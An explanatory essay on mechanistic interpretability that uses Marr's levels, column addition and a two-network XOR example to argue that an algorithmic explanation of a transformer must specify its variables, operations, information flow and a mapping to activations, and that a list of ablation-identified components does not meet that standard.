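# Algorithmic explanations of neural network behaviour: what they must specify, and why a list of active components is not one

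## Background: levels of explanation and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these rules by examining the computations inside the network. They often report finding "the algorithm" behind a behaviour. A behaviour is a regularity in a model's outputs over a stated range of inputs, such as correctly completing a surname that appeared earlier in the text. An algorithm is a series of definite steps that turns an input into an output. Judging such a report requires a little theory of explanation and some knowledge of how these networks work.

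### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at MIT in the 1970s, distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information. He described them in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of a book on vision, using a supermarket cash register as his main example.

The top level, which Marr called the computational theory, concerns what the machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition, whatever notation the register uses for numbers and whatever procedure it uses to add them.

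The second level concerns how the machine does it. An explanation at this level must specify a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. A cash register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. The choices of representation and algorithm depend on each other. Decimal notation makes it easy to see that a number is a power of ten and hard to see that it is a power of two, and binary notation reverses this, so a procedure that is simple in one notation may be awkward in the other.

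The third level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register but use a pencil instead of transistors. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that plays noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm that never loses.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper that still had four levels, illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would compute it with one algorithm, and an engineer with a laser and photographic plates would use a very different one. Knowing which task a system performs is therefore not enough to determine which procedure it follows.

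Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that the same parts produce different phenomena when put together differently. In their example from cell biology, two elements each inhibit the other. Over a broad range of conditions, this arrangement acts as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal has dropped well below that strength. The arrangement explains this behaviour, whichever molecules fill the two roles. Bechtel and Shagrir also warn against reading Marr's levels as levels of size. A description of the algorithm is a different kind of description from an inventory of parts, so describing the parts at a larger scale does not produce it.

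### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

From there the text passes through a stack of blocks, each consisting of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. (Researchers often call a whole block a "layer" too.) Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them rather than overwriting them. If h is the set of vectors entering a block, the attention layer produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP layer produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream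 and treat it as a communication channel. Every layer reads its input from the stream and writes its output to it, but the stream itself does no processing. Because the vectors are long, different layers can use different parts of the stream, and a late layer can read something that a much earlier one wrote.

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Heads move information from one token position to another, and each does two separable jobs. One is to set how much each earlier position counts. Two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, turn the vectors in the stream into "queries" and "keys", and the match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one gives a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The other job is to fix what moves. Two further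 matrices, W_V and W_O, extract something from the vector at the earlier position and convert it into what the head writes at the current one. If x_j is the vector at position j, and A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the sum

Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The attention weights A depend only on W_Q and W_K, and what the head copies depends only on W_V and W_O. A picture of A therefore shows where the head attends but not what it copies from there.

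An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe attention as routing information between positions and MLP layers as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

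After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of being the next token. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs through the whole stack again.

In very small models, these pieces can combine into a procedure that a person can state. Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no blocks. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so at best it reproduces how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With a single attention layer and no MLP layer, the model can also use rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the logit of C". For example, a head might respond to "in" by attending to an earlier "keep" and raising the logit of "mind". Elhage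 and colleagues showed how to convert the raw weights of such a model into tables of these rules.

The layers run in the same order on every input. In GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 with 96 layers, layer 10 always runs after layer 9 and before layer 11, and each head in layer 10 always writes something to the stream. Some recent designs run only a selection of the MLP parts for each token, but the order of the layers stays the same. If one head acts before another, it does so because of the network's design, whatever the task. The order also does not show which head uses the output of which, since a head in layer 9 may read what a head in layer 5 wrote or may read something else.

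### Components, circuits and ablation

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out and intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature. Researchers began using features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A feature is a pattern across many neurons, usually a direction in the space of their values, that corresponds more closely to one recognisable thing.

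A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, containing the components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that reproduces a capability over a whole dataset of prompts. Others trace how features interact to produce the model's answer to one prompt, and the resulting circuit may be of little use for explaining its answers to other prompts.

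The usual way to find out whether a component matters is ablation, which means replacing its output and watching what happens to the model's. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation substitutes zeros. It is simple, but it can put later layers into a state they never meet in normal use. If a head always writes roughly the same constant and later layers depend on it, removing the constant does damage that has nothing to do with the input.
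- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs. This keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies from one input to the next.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on some other input. The value is one the model really does produce, though it carries information about the wrong text.

Activation patching uses the same kind of substitution with a carefully chosen pair of inputs. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", saves an internal value from the second run and inserts it at the same place in the first. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the inserted value carried some of the difference between the two countries. (Path patching, a finer version, replaces only what one component sends to one chosen recipient.)

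Suppose a model reads "Maria Keller arrived late, and nobody had warned Maria" and predicts "Keller". A researcher mean-ablates one attention head over a few hundred prompts of this form, and the logit of the correct surname falls sharply. The result shows that the prediction depends on the head's output on these prompts, but not what the head does. The head may find the earlier "Maria" and copy the token after it, copy the most recent surname regardless of whose it is, or only signal that a surname is due while another component supplies the right one. All three would give the same ablation result on prompts with a single person. Mentioning an Anna Roth in the text as well would distinguish the first two, because a head that copies the most recent surname would then sometimes produce "Roth".

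If ablating the head does not change the model's behaviour, the model may still normally use the head, because later components sometimes compensate for its loss. Barez and colleagues list this "hydra effect" among the reasons why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### The ambition to recover algorithms

The aim of recovering whole algorithms, rather than only identifying which parts matter, took its present form in the work on circuits that Olah and colleagues began in 2020 on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their best-known case is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They looked at the weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one and found strong positive values laid out in the shape of the curve. They wrote that one could read a curve-detection algorithm directly off such patterns. To test this, they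 set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-made neurons with the natural ones and found that they responded similarly across a range of curve radii and orientations.

This is strong evidence of a kind that ablation cannot supply, since someone who knew only where the curve detectors were could not have built one. But Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they could not fully rule out that the neurons sometimes fire for something other than a curve.

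A comparison with reverse engineering guided this work. In reverse engineering, a programmer reconstructs readable source code from the machine instructions of a compiled program. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights to those instructions, and working out what a neuron represents to naming a variable. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, pointed out that a reverse engineer needs to understand both the variables and the operations, because a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and x and y get their meaning from the operations that use them. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to transformers, though only to models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and said that they remained very far from reverse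 engineering a large model in full. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, still gives the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

The analogy fails in one respect, because a compiled program comes from source code, while training produces a network's weights directly from an objective, as Olah noted in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Since there is no original source code to recover, there is no guarantee that a short, readable program fits the network well.

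Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels the results of mechanistic interpretability belong to. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand, which would put it at the second level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places its strength at the third, in showing how particular weights and activations implement particular functions. Each description probably fits part of the published work. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers usually first identify a minimal part of the network that drives the behaviour, and then attach an algorithmic interpretation to it. They can complete the first stage without attempting the second.

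Marr thought neurophysiology had got stuck at much the same point. Physiologists had found cells in the visual system that responded to hands, but Marr wrote that "finding a hand-detector certainly did not allow us to program one". When has someone found the procedure a network follows, rather than only the place where it happens?

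## What an algorithmic explanation commits its author to

Someone who reports finding the procedure a network follows makes several claims, and some may be true while others are false. A simple arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish these claims.

### Two ways to add 47 and 38

Most people learn at school to add in columns. To add 47 and 38, a pupil adds the units digits, 7 and 8, to get 15, then writes 5 and carries 1. The pupil then adds the tens digits, 4 and 3, and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A younger child might instead count up from 47, making a pencil stroke for each number, and stop after 38 strokes, which also gives 85.

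Column addition and counting up are both algorithms in the ordinary sense of computer science, rote procedures that someone can carry out without judgement. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives column addition as a familiar example. The two methods compute the same function, since they agree on every pair of whole numbers. But column addition uses separate digits and a carry, while counting up uses a running total and the number of strokes still to make, so there is a carry to look for only in column addition. An onlooker could work out that 7 and 8 make more than ten, but a child who adds them by counting up never uses that fact.

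Behaviour sometimes reveals which algorithm a system is using. Asked for 47 + 38, a pupil who forgets the carry answers 75, while a child who counts up and miscounts by one answers 84 or 86. Counting also takes longer when the second number is large. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking for this kind of evidence in the edge cases and breakdown patterns of neural networks. Such evidence is not always available. A transformer normally sends every token through the same number of layers, so if it gives the answer as a single token, 47 + 38 takes as long as 47 + 2. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two systems that compute the same function and cannot be told apart by their behaviour at the point of response, although a single internal recording can distinguish them.

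Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce them by the same procedure. Zenon Pylyshyn made strong equivalence the standard for theories of the mind. He pointed out in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) that computers routinely do arithmetic with binary numbers and special-purpose operations, so a program that gets every sum right may add differently from a person. An algorithmic explanation of a network is a claim that the stated procedure and the network are strongly equivalent.

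### The six commitments

An algorithmic explanation has six parts. The table applies them to an imaginary case in which a researcher studies a language model and claims that it adds numbers column by column.

| The author states | For the adding model | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs and behaviour covered | For any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, the model outputs their sum | The model outputs something else for a pair in this range |
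| The intermediate variables and their possible values | Sum of the units digits (0 to 18), carry (0 or 1), tens total (0 to 19) | A step needs some other quantity or value, or changing a variable never makes a difference |
| The operation at each step | The carry is 1 if the units digits sum to ten or more, and otherwise 0 | The step gives a different result for some pair in the range |
| The information flow | The tens step reads the carry but not the units digit of the answer | The tens total stays the same when only the carry changes, or changes with the units digit alone |
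| That the steps together yield the behaviour | A stranger can write an adding program from these rules | The program and the model disagree, or the stranger has to guess at a step |
| An alignment map | The MLP layer of block 5 computes the carry and writes it along one direction in the residual stream | Switching that activation from its value for 1 to its value for 0 does not turn 85 into 75 |

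The other entries depend on the range of inputs. The carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers, but it can reach 2 when adding three, as in 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that a complete description of a phenomenon includes the conditions that prevent or modify it, and what happens in situations that arise only in a laboratory. For the adding model, these might include sums written in words or numbers with a zero in front. An author may leave such cases out but has to say so. The author also has to account for the model's outputs, including its mistakes. If the model answers 75 to 47 + 38, a procedure that always gives the right answer does not explain that output.

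Pylyshyn invented an example of how a narrow range of observations can mislead. A box emits electrical spikes, and a double spike normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer signal. A program that reproduces this pattern would be easy to write. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which the double spike is i, the single spike is e and the longer signal is c. The pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German words. The program would fit every observation, but its author would learn almost nothing from it about how the box works.

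Without a requirement to specify intermediate variables, it would be hard to reject a network's code and weights as an algorithmic explanation, since they form a complete procedure that anyone can run and that reproduces the behaviour exactly. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that applying Marr's algorithmic level to a trained network without some interpretation yields only this procedure. The representations are then the vectors, and the algorithm is the forward pass, meaning one run through all the layers. This does not tell a reader whether the model carries when it adds. The author therefore has to name quantities that mean something in the task, such as a units digit or a carry, and list the values they can take.

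Stating the operations is harder than it looks, because ordinary verbs can hide gaps in the explanation. Craver warns against filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" when they stand in for an activity that nobody has identified. They are harmless as acknowledged placeholders, but people forget that they are placeholders. "This layer processes the carry" could mean that the layer computes the carry, moves it to the tens position or adds it to the tens digits. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) finds a similar gap in studies that use ablation or activation patching to link components to a behaviour without describing the process that produces it. The stated rule also has to work over the whole range of inputs. "Add the units digits and write down the result" is correct for 42 + 35 but not for 47 + 38.

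Steps are ordered in the information flow when one needs the result of another. A pupil can add the tens digits, 4 and 3, before looking at the units, add the carry afterwards, and still be doing column addition. The tens total does not depend on the units digit of the answer, even though most pupils write that digit first. An explanation of a transformer must state these dependencies, not just the order of the layers.

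The flow also includes conditions and loops. Counting up is a loop that adds one to the total and takes one from the strokes left until none remain. A standard transformer runs each block only once per token, so anyone who claims that a model counts up must say whether the 38 repetitions happen in successive blocks or over a series of written tokens. A model with twelve blocks could not fit them into one pass at one repetition per block.

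Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that someone could turn into a working program. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs agree with the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also closely match the model's activations. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms with a similar aim, which require an interpretation to approximate each part of the network's computation as well as its final output. These further requirements matter because a program that adds by counting up is as runnable as one that adds in columns, and both match the model's outputs wherever its sums are correct, so choosing either as the explanation requires further evidence connecting it to the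 model.

### What the author may leave open

An author can meet these commitments with much less than a full description of the network. The model might represent a carry as the number 1, as −3.7 or as a pattern over hundreds of numbers, and two models that differ in this way can still follow the same procedure. The author has to specify in the map how to read the carry in the model under study, but does not have to list the exact weights or explain why training produced column addition instead of some other method.

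The notation is part of the algorithm. Adding 47 and 38 takes one carry in decimal but four in binary, and they arise in different places. "The model carries" is therefore incomplete until the author says what kind of digits the model uses.

Every procedure also relies on operations that it does not break down further. Pylyshyn uses the term functional architecture for a system's basic operations and its ways of encoding, storing and retrieving information. In a transformer, the natural choice of basic operations is what one attention head or one MLP layer can do. An author can then state the rule for the carry without explaining how individual neurons compare a sum with ten. Whether that is detailed enough depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants guarantees about a model's behaviour needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor or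 steer it.

### Does the explanation have to say where?

The alignment map is the most disputed of the six. Marr stated the cash register's procedure without describing the machine's parts, and a child with a pencil can follow the same procedure. If an algorithm is independent of the hardware, it seems odd to require an explanation of the algorithm to mention the hardware.

Some philosophers of psychology defend explanations that do not map a model's components onto parts of the brain. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* gives the example of Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has separate components such as a phonological loop, for speech sounds, and a visuospatial sketchpad, for images. The model describes these components by their function, so their positions in its diagram need not correspond to locations in the brain. Frances Egan argues that one can explain a mental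 capacity by saying which mathematical function the system computes and how computing it amounts to having that capacity in the system's normal surroundings. She holds that this can be a genuine explanation even if it does not map clearly onto known neural mechanisms.

Craver distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from "how-actually" models, which describe the ones that do. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales will multiply numbers correctly, but most people do not multiply that way. Daniel Weiskopf notes in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) that a programmer can simulate vision using symbols and operations on them without claiming that the visual system contains either.

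Craver's main case is a model that meets nearly every demand in the table. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. The equations have intermediate variables, n, m and h, and exact rules for how these change with voltage and time. The potassium current, for instance, is G·n⁴·(V − V_K), where G is the maximum conductance, V is the voltage across the membrane relative to its resting value, and V_K is the voltage at which the current stops. Solving the equations gives the shape of the pulse. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind, in which particles move within the membrane and let ions through. They thought very different equations would probably have predicted the pulse equally well. On Craver's account, the explanation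 came only later, when researchers found the protein channels that open and close in the membrane.

The general principle behind this judgement comes from the philosophical literature on mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, a mechanism explains the behaviour of a whole by the organisation and activities of its components. Craver likewise requires an explanation to give a mechanism's entities, activities and organisation, so a list of entities is not enough. In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver added a rule about models, called the model-to-mechanism mapping. Mechanistic Validity, a website on how to evaluate claims about circuits, summarises the rule as requiring that the model's variables correspond to identifiable components or activities in the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations in the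 mechanism.

Separating claims about a task from claims about a particular model resolves much of the disagreement. Carrying is a way to add whether or not any network does it, but the claim that a particular model adds by carrying means that something inside the model takes one value when the units digits reach ten and another when they do not, and that the tens digit of the answer depends on it. An author who cannot identify this component cannot change it to see whether an answer of 85 becomes 75, and has only indirect evidence, such as errors and timing. Psychologists often have to rely on such evidence, though *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that even they cannot choose between rival procedures unless the states in the procedure correlate with types of brain state. People who study neural networks have less reason to rely on it, since they can record and change any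 activation exactly. A claim that a model follows a procedure therefore needs a map from the procedure's states to the model's activations.

The map is a rule for reading a variable from the activations, and it may combine thousands of neurons across several layers. This removes most of the worry about location, since the components can keep their functional descriptions. It also allows more than one correct map. Williams and colleagues think the best division of a network into parts depends on what the researcher wants to understand or control, and they reject the idea that there is one true division. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They want the stages of an explanation to be "locatable" in the model's layers, and define explanatory faithfulness by comparing activations layer by layer. Few procedures have one step per layer, so an author usually has to decide which layers belong to which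 step. The rule's own computation must also be limited, because a flexible enough rule could take the digits from the activations and compute the carry itself, even if the network does not.

A map of active components is only as useful as the procedure it locates. Love (2015) makes this point about brain imaging, which critics have compared to phrenology, in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*. In one of Love's examples, researchers fitted a model of category learning to people's choices and used it to calculate two hidden quantities on each trial: how strongly the person recognised the item, and how much feedback corrected an error. They found that activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, followed both. The evidence is only correlational, but the researchers could say exactly which quantities they were looking for.

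### The Mechanistic Validity framework

The Mechanistic Validity website turns demands like these into a checklist. The site is unsigned, and two of its pages are dated 16 May 2026. It is one proposal, not an agreed standard, but it is unusually explicit about algorithmic claims. According to its page *Algorithmic Mode*, such a claim must specify the operation each step performs, the output this produces, and how outputs pass from step to step. Carrying out the procedure on the claimed inputs must give the claimed outputs. The claim must also map each step to the head or MLP layer responsible for it. "L5H1 attends to the previous token", where L5H1 is head 1 of layer 5, would fail because it leaves out what the head copies and where it writes that information.

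The site requires two kinds of experimental evidence for an algorithmic claim. Path patching has to show that one step feeds another, and the circuit has to reproduce the behaviour while the rest of the network is ablated. The second test is weaker than it sounds because a circuit running alone still uses the network's own weights, so it can pass even if nobody knows what any of its parts does. Passing it therefore doesn't show that a stranger could code the procedure.

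Mechanistic Validity also ranks kinds of claim by how much they commit their author to. Here they are from most to least, with examples for the adding model:

- Computational: which function the model computes and why it is the right one. "The model outputs the sum because, in the text it learned from, the sum is what follows the equals sign."
- Algorithmic: which procedure it follows. "It adds the units digits, works out the carry and adds the carry to the tens digits."
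- Representational: what information it holds, where and in what form. "After block 5, one direction in the residual stream shows whether there is a carry."
- Functional: what a single component does to its input. "The MLP layer of block 5 writes a fixed vector whenever the units digits sum to ten or more."
- Connection: which components feed which. "That MLP layer reads what two heads in block 4 wrote."
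- Topographic: which components take part. "Those two heads and that MLP layer matter for addition."

A seventh kind of claim, about activation statistics (how often a feature is active, for example), is not ranked. The ranking comes with the rule that evidence for one kind of claim does not support a higher kind without further evidence specific to that kind. The rule is sound, but a claim of one kind does not always require the kinds below it. Someone could find the direction that represents the carry without knowing which component writes it, and so could make a representational claim without the lower-ranked functional claim.

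The scheme also seems unsettled. The site's taxonomy page has a different list of seven kinds, including "architectural" and "transportable" claims, and *How to Audit a Claim* has a list of five. *Interpretive Validity* requires interchange interventions before anyone makes an algorithmic claim, while *Algorithmic Mode* requires path patching and an isolated circuit. An author who cites the framework should therefore say which page they followed.

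The pages are all meant to prevent the same error, which *Design Principles* calls level inflation: reporting a result about which parts carry a behaviour as if it were a result about the procedure. *Interpretive Validity* shows how easily this happens with the sentence "L9H9 is a name-mover", which describes a head that helps a language model complete a sentence with the right person's name. The sentence could mean that the model needs this head for the behaviour, that the head carries out the copying step of a procedure, or that the head's function is to identify the right person. Ablating the head supports only the first meaning.

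## Why naming the active components is not enough

Research on a circuit usually starts with a list of the components that matter to a behaviour. *Implementational Mode*, the Mechanistic Validity page on such lists, treats each one as a set. The list identifies which heads or layers take part, but not what they do, how they connect or what procedure they follow. Even for this limited claim, the page asks for at least two kinds of ablation, because setting activations to zero can itself do damage, and for evidence that neighbouring heads in the same layer have little effect. Adding the order in which the components act and the connections between them would still leave out the operations that an algorithm must specify.

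### From a list to a wiring diagram

Suppose the researcher studying the adding model reports that two heads in block 4 and the MLP layer of block 5 matter for addition. A programmer could not implement the model's method from this report, because it doesn't specify what the components compute. As with the head in the surname example, ablation could flag them whether they work out a carry, look up memorised sums or only estimate the rough size of the answer.

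The active components may not do anything specific to addition, because a component can matter to a behaviour simply by mattering to nearly everything the model does. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a search for the components that carry a cue into a model's explanation of its own answer. The 24 highest-scoring components recovered the effect 2.42 times as well as random ones, but the measurement failed a check on whether it could distinguish components that carry the cue from components that are important in general. Attention heads that do several jobs cause a similar problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts several unrelated functions at the same time.

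Neuroscientists ran into these difficulties earlier. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried their field's methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. To damage a transistor, they forced its input high so that it stayed on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Damage to any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 more it stopped only one. Damage to the rest made no difference.

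Some of the 186 transistors would count as Donkey Kong transistors by the usual logic of such studies. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and the result would be unlikely to carry over to other games. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already made the point with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that all those with display faults have damage to the video card. More discoveries like this would map the necessary parts without explaining how the computer works.

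Adding the order in which the components run to the list makes little difference. The layers run in the same order whatever the task, so anyone who has the list and knows the architecture already knows the order. The order does rule out some explanations, since the heads in block 4 cannot use the output of block 5 within one pass. When a model writes out its working over many tokens, the order in which components become active can also vary with the task, so it is worth reporting. But a programmer given both the list and the order still wouldn't know what to do at each step.

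Connections between components are more informative than a list of components, because they rule out some procedures. If path patching shows that the MLP layer of block 5 does not use a certain head's output, any explanation in which the layer reads from that head is wrong. But quite different procedures can have similar connections. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes two well-known circuits in which an earlier head writes to the residual stream and a later head reads what it wrote. One circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the other completes a sentence with the right person's name.

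Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of their chip, which another team had reconstructed from microscope images. They call it a crucial first step towards their simulation, and it was accurate enough for the simulated chip to run the games. They also used an algorithm to sort the transistors into types by their connections, but the results left them nowhere near understanding how the processor works.

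### Two networks for XOR

The wiring of a network does not determine the operations it performs, as a small example shows. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two different networks can compute it with the same wiring. In each, two hidden units, H1 and H2, both read a and b, and an output unit reads H1 and H2. Every unit adds up its inputs, each weighted by 1 or −1, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

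| Unit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | OR: 1 if a + b > 0.5 | "a and not b": 1 if a − b > 0.5 |
| H2 | NAND ("not both"): 1 if −a − b > −1.5 | "b and not a": 1 if b − a > 0.5 |
| Output | AND: 1 if H1 + H2 > 1.5 | OR: 1 if H1 + H2 > 0.5 |

Network A checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Network B has a separate detector for each of the two cases in which the answer is 1. Here is what every unit does on every input:

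| a | b | A: H1 (OR) | A: H2 (NAND) | A: output (AND) | B: H1 (a and not b) | B: H2 (b and not a) | B: output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have three units, the same six connections and the same outputs, and removing any unit causes errors in either one. In network A, each hidden unit averages 0.75 over the four inputs. Fixing H1 at this average makes the network wrong on input 0, 0, and fixing H2 there makes it wrong on 1, 1. In network B the averages are 0.25, and the errors are on 1, 0 and 0, 1. Mean ablation therefore gives all four hidden units the same score, a drop in accuracy from 100% to 75%. Fixing the output unit at 0 or 1 makes half the answers wrong in both networks, and cutting any one of the six connections causes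 at least one error.

(Zero ablation of a hidden unit is less even. Network A then answers 0 to everything and makes two errors, while network B makes one. Fixing the unit at 1 instead reverses these numbers.)

Someone who has only the list, the order, the wiring and these accuracy scores cannot tell which network is which, because the networks differ in what their hidden units compute. For example, H2 is 1 in network A and 0 in network B when the input is 0, 0. Swapping hidden values between inputs also distinguishes the networks. An engineer who wants network A to compute OR instead of XOR can fix H2 at 1, but the same edit makes network B output 1 for every input.

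If a wiring diagram of three units includes the weights and thresholds, a reader can work out the operations from them. For a language model, including them means adding back millions or billions of numbers, and somebody still has to find the operations in them.

### Lists that change with the analysis

Researchers may also arrive at different lists for the same behaviour, depending on how they search. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured the size of this effect in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, when it completes a sentence with the right person's name. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible reports.

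Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to substitute for an ablated value, how to measure success and how large a circuit to keep. Every option came from published code. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved. Of the 15,840 combinations Mahale ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule. Two of these combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

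Circuit size explains much of this disagreement, because a circuit of ten connections and one of ten thousand will get different descriptions. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. That is still high for a claim about whether something happens early or late in a network. Random circuits of matching size disagreed more, at 38.2%, so the searches do find something. But Mahale studied only one model on one task, and just over half of the surviving circuits came from a single measure of success, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other cases.

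Comparing lists brings in further choices, and the rule for breaking ties can make two models appear to share much of their machinery. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists with eight heads in common would give. Many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by taking heads in the order of their numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the scores had not changed. A separate scoring method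 that produced no ties at the cut-off gave an overlap of 0.006, close to chance.

A single model can also contain several circuits for one behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for them in GPT-2 with the same kind of sentences as Mahale. They changed a search algorithm to penalise reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each pick the right name every time when all other connections are set to zero. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Across twenty searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

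Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that gets 86.7% of the sentences right by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cuts it to about 31%. An experimenter who removed connections one at a time would probably have left all three off a list of active components.

The search could choose any connections that work while the rest of the network is switched off, so the intact model may not rely on every circuit the search found. Chen and colleagues think the circuits are all active in normal operation. They still consider circuit discovery worthwhile, as long as nobody mistakes one circuit for the only mechanism.

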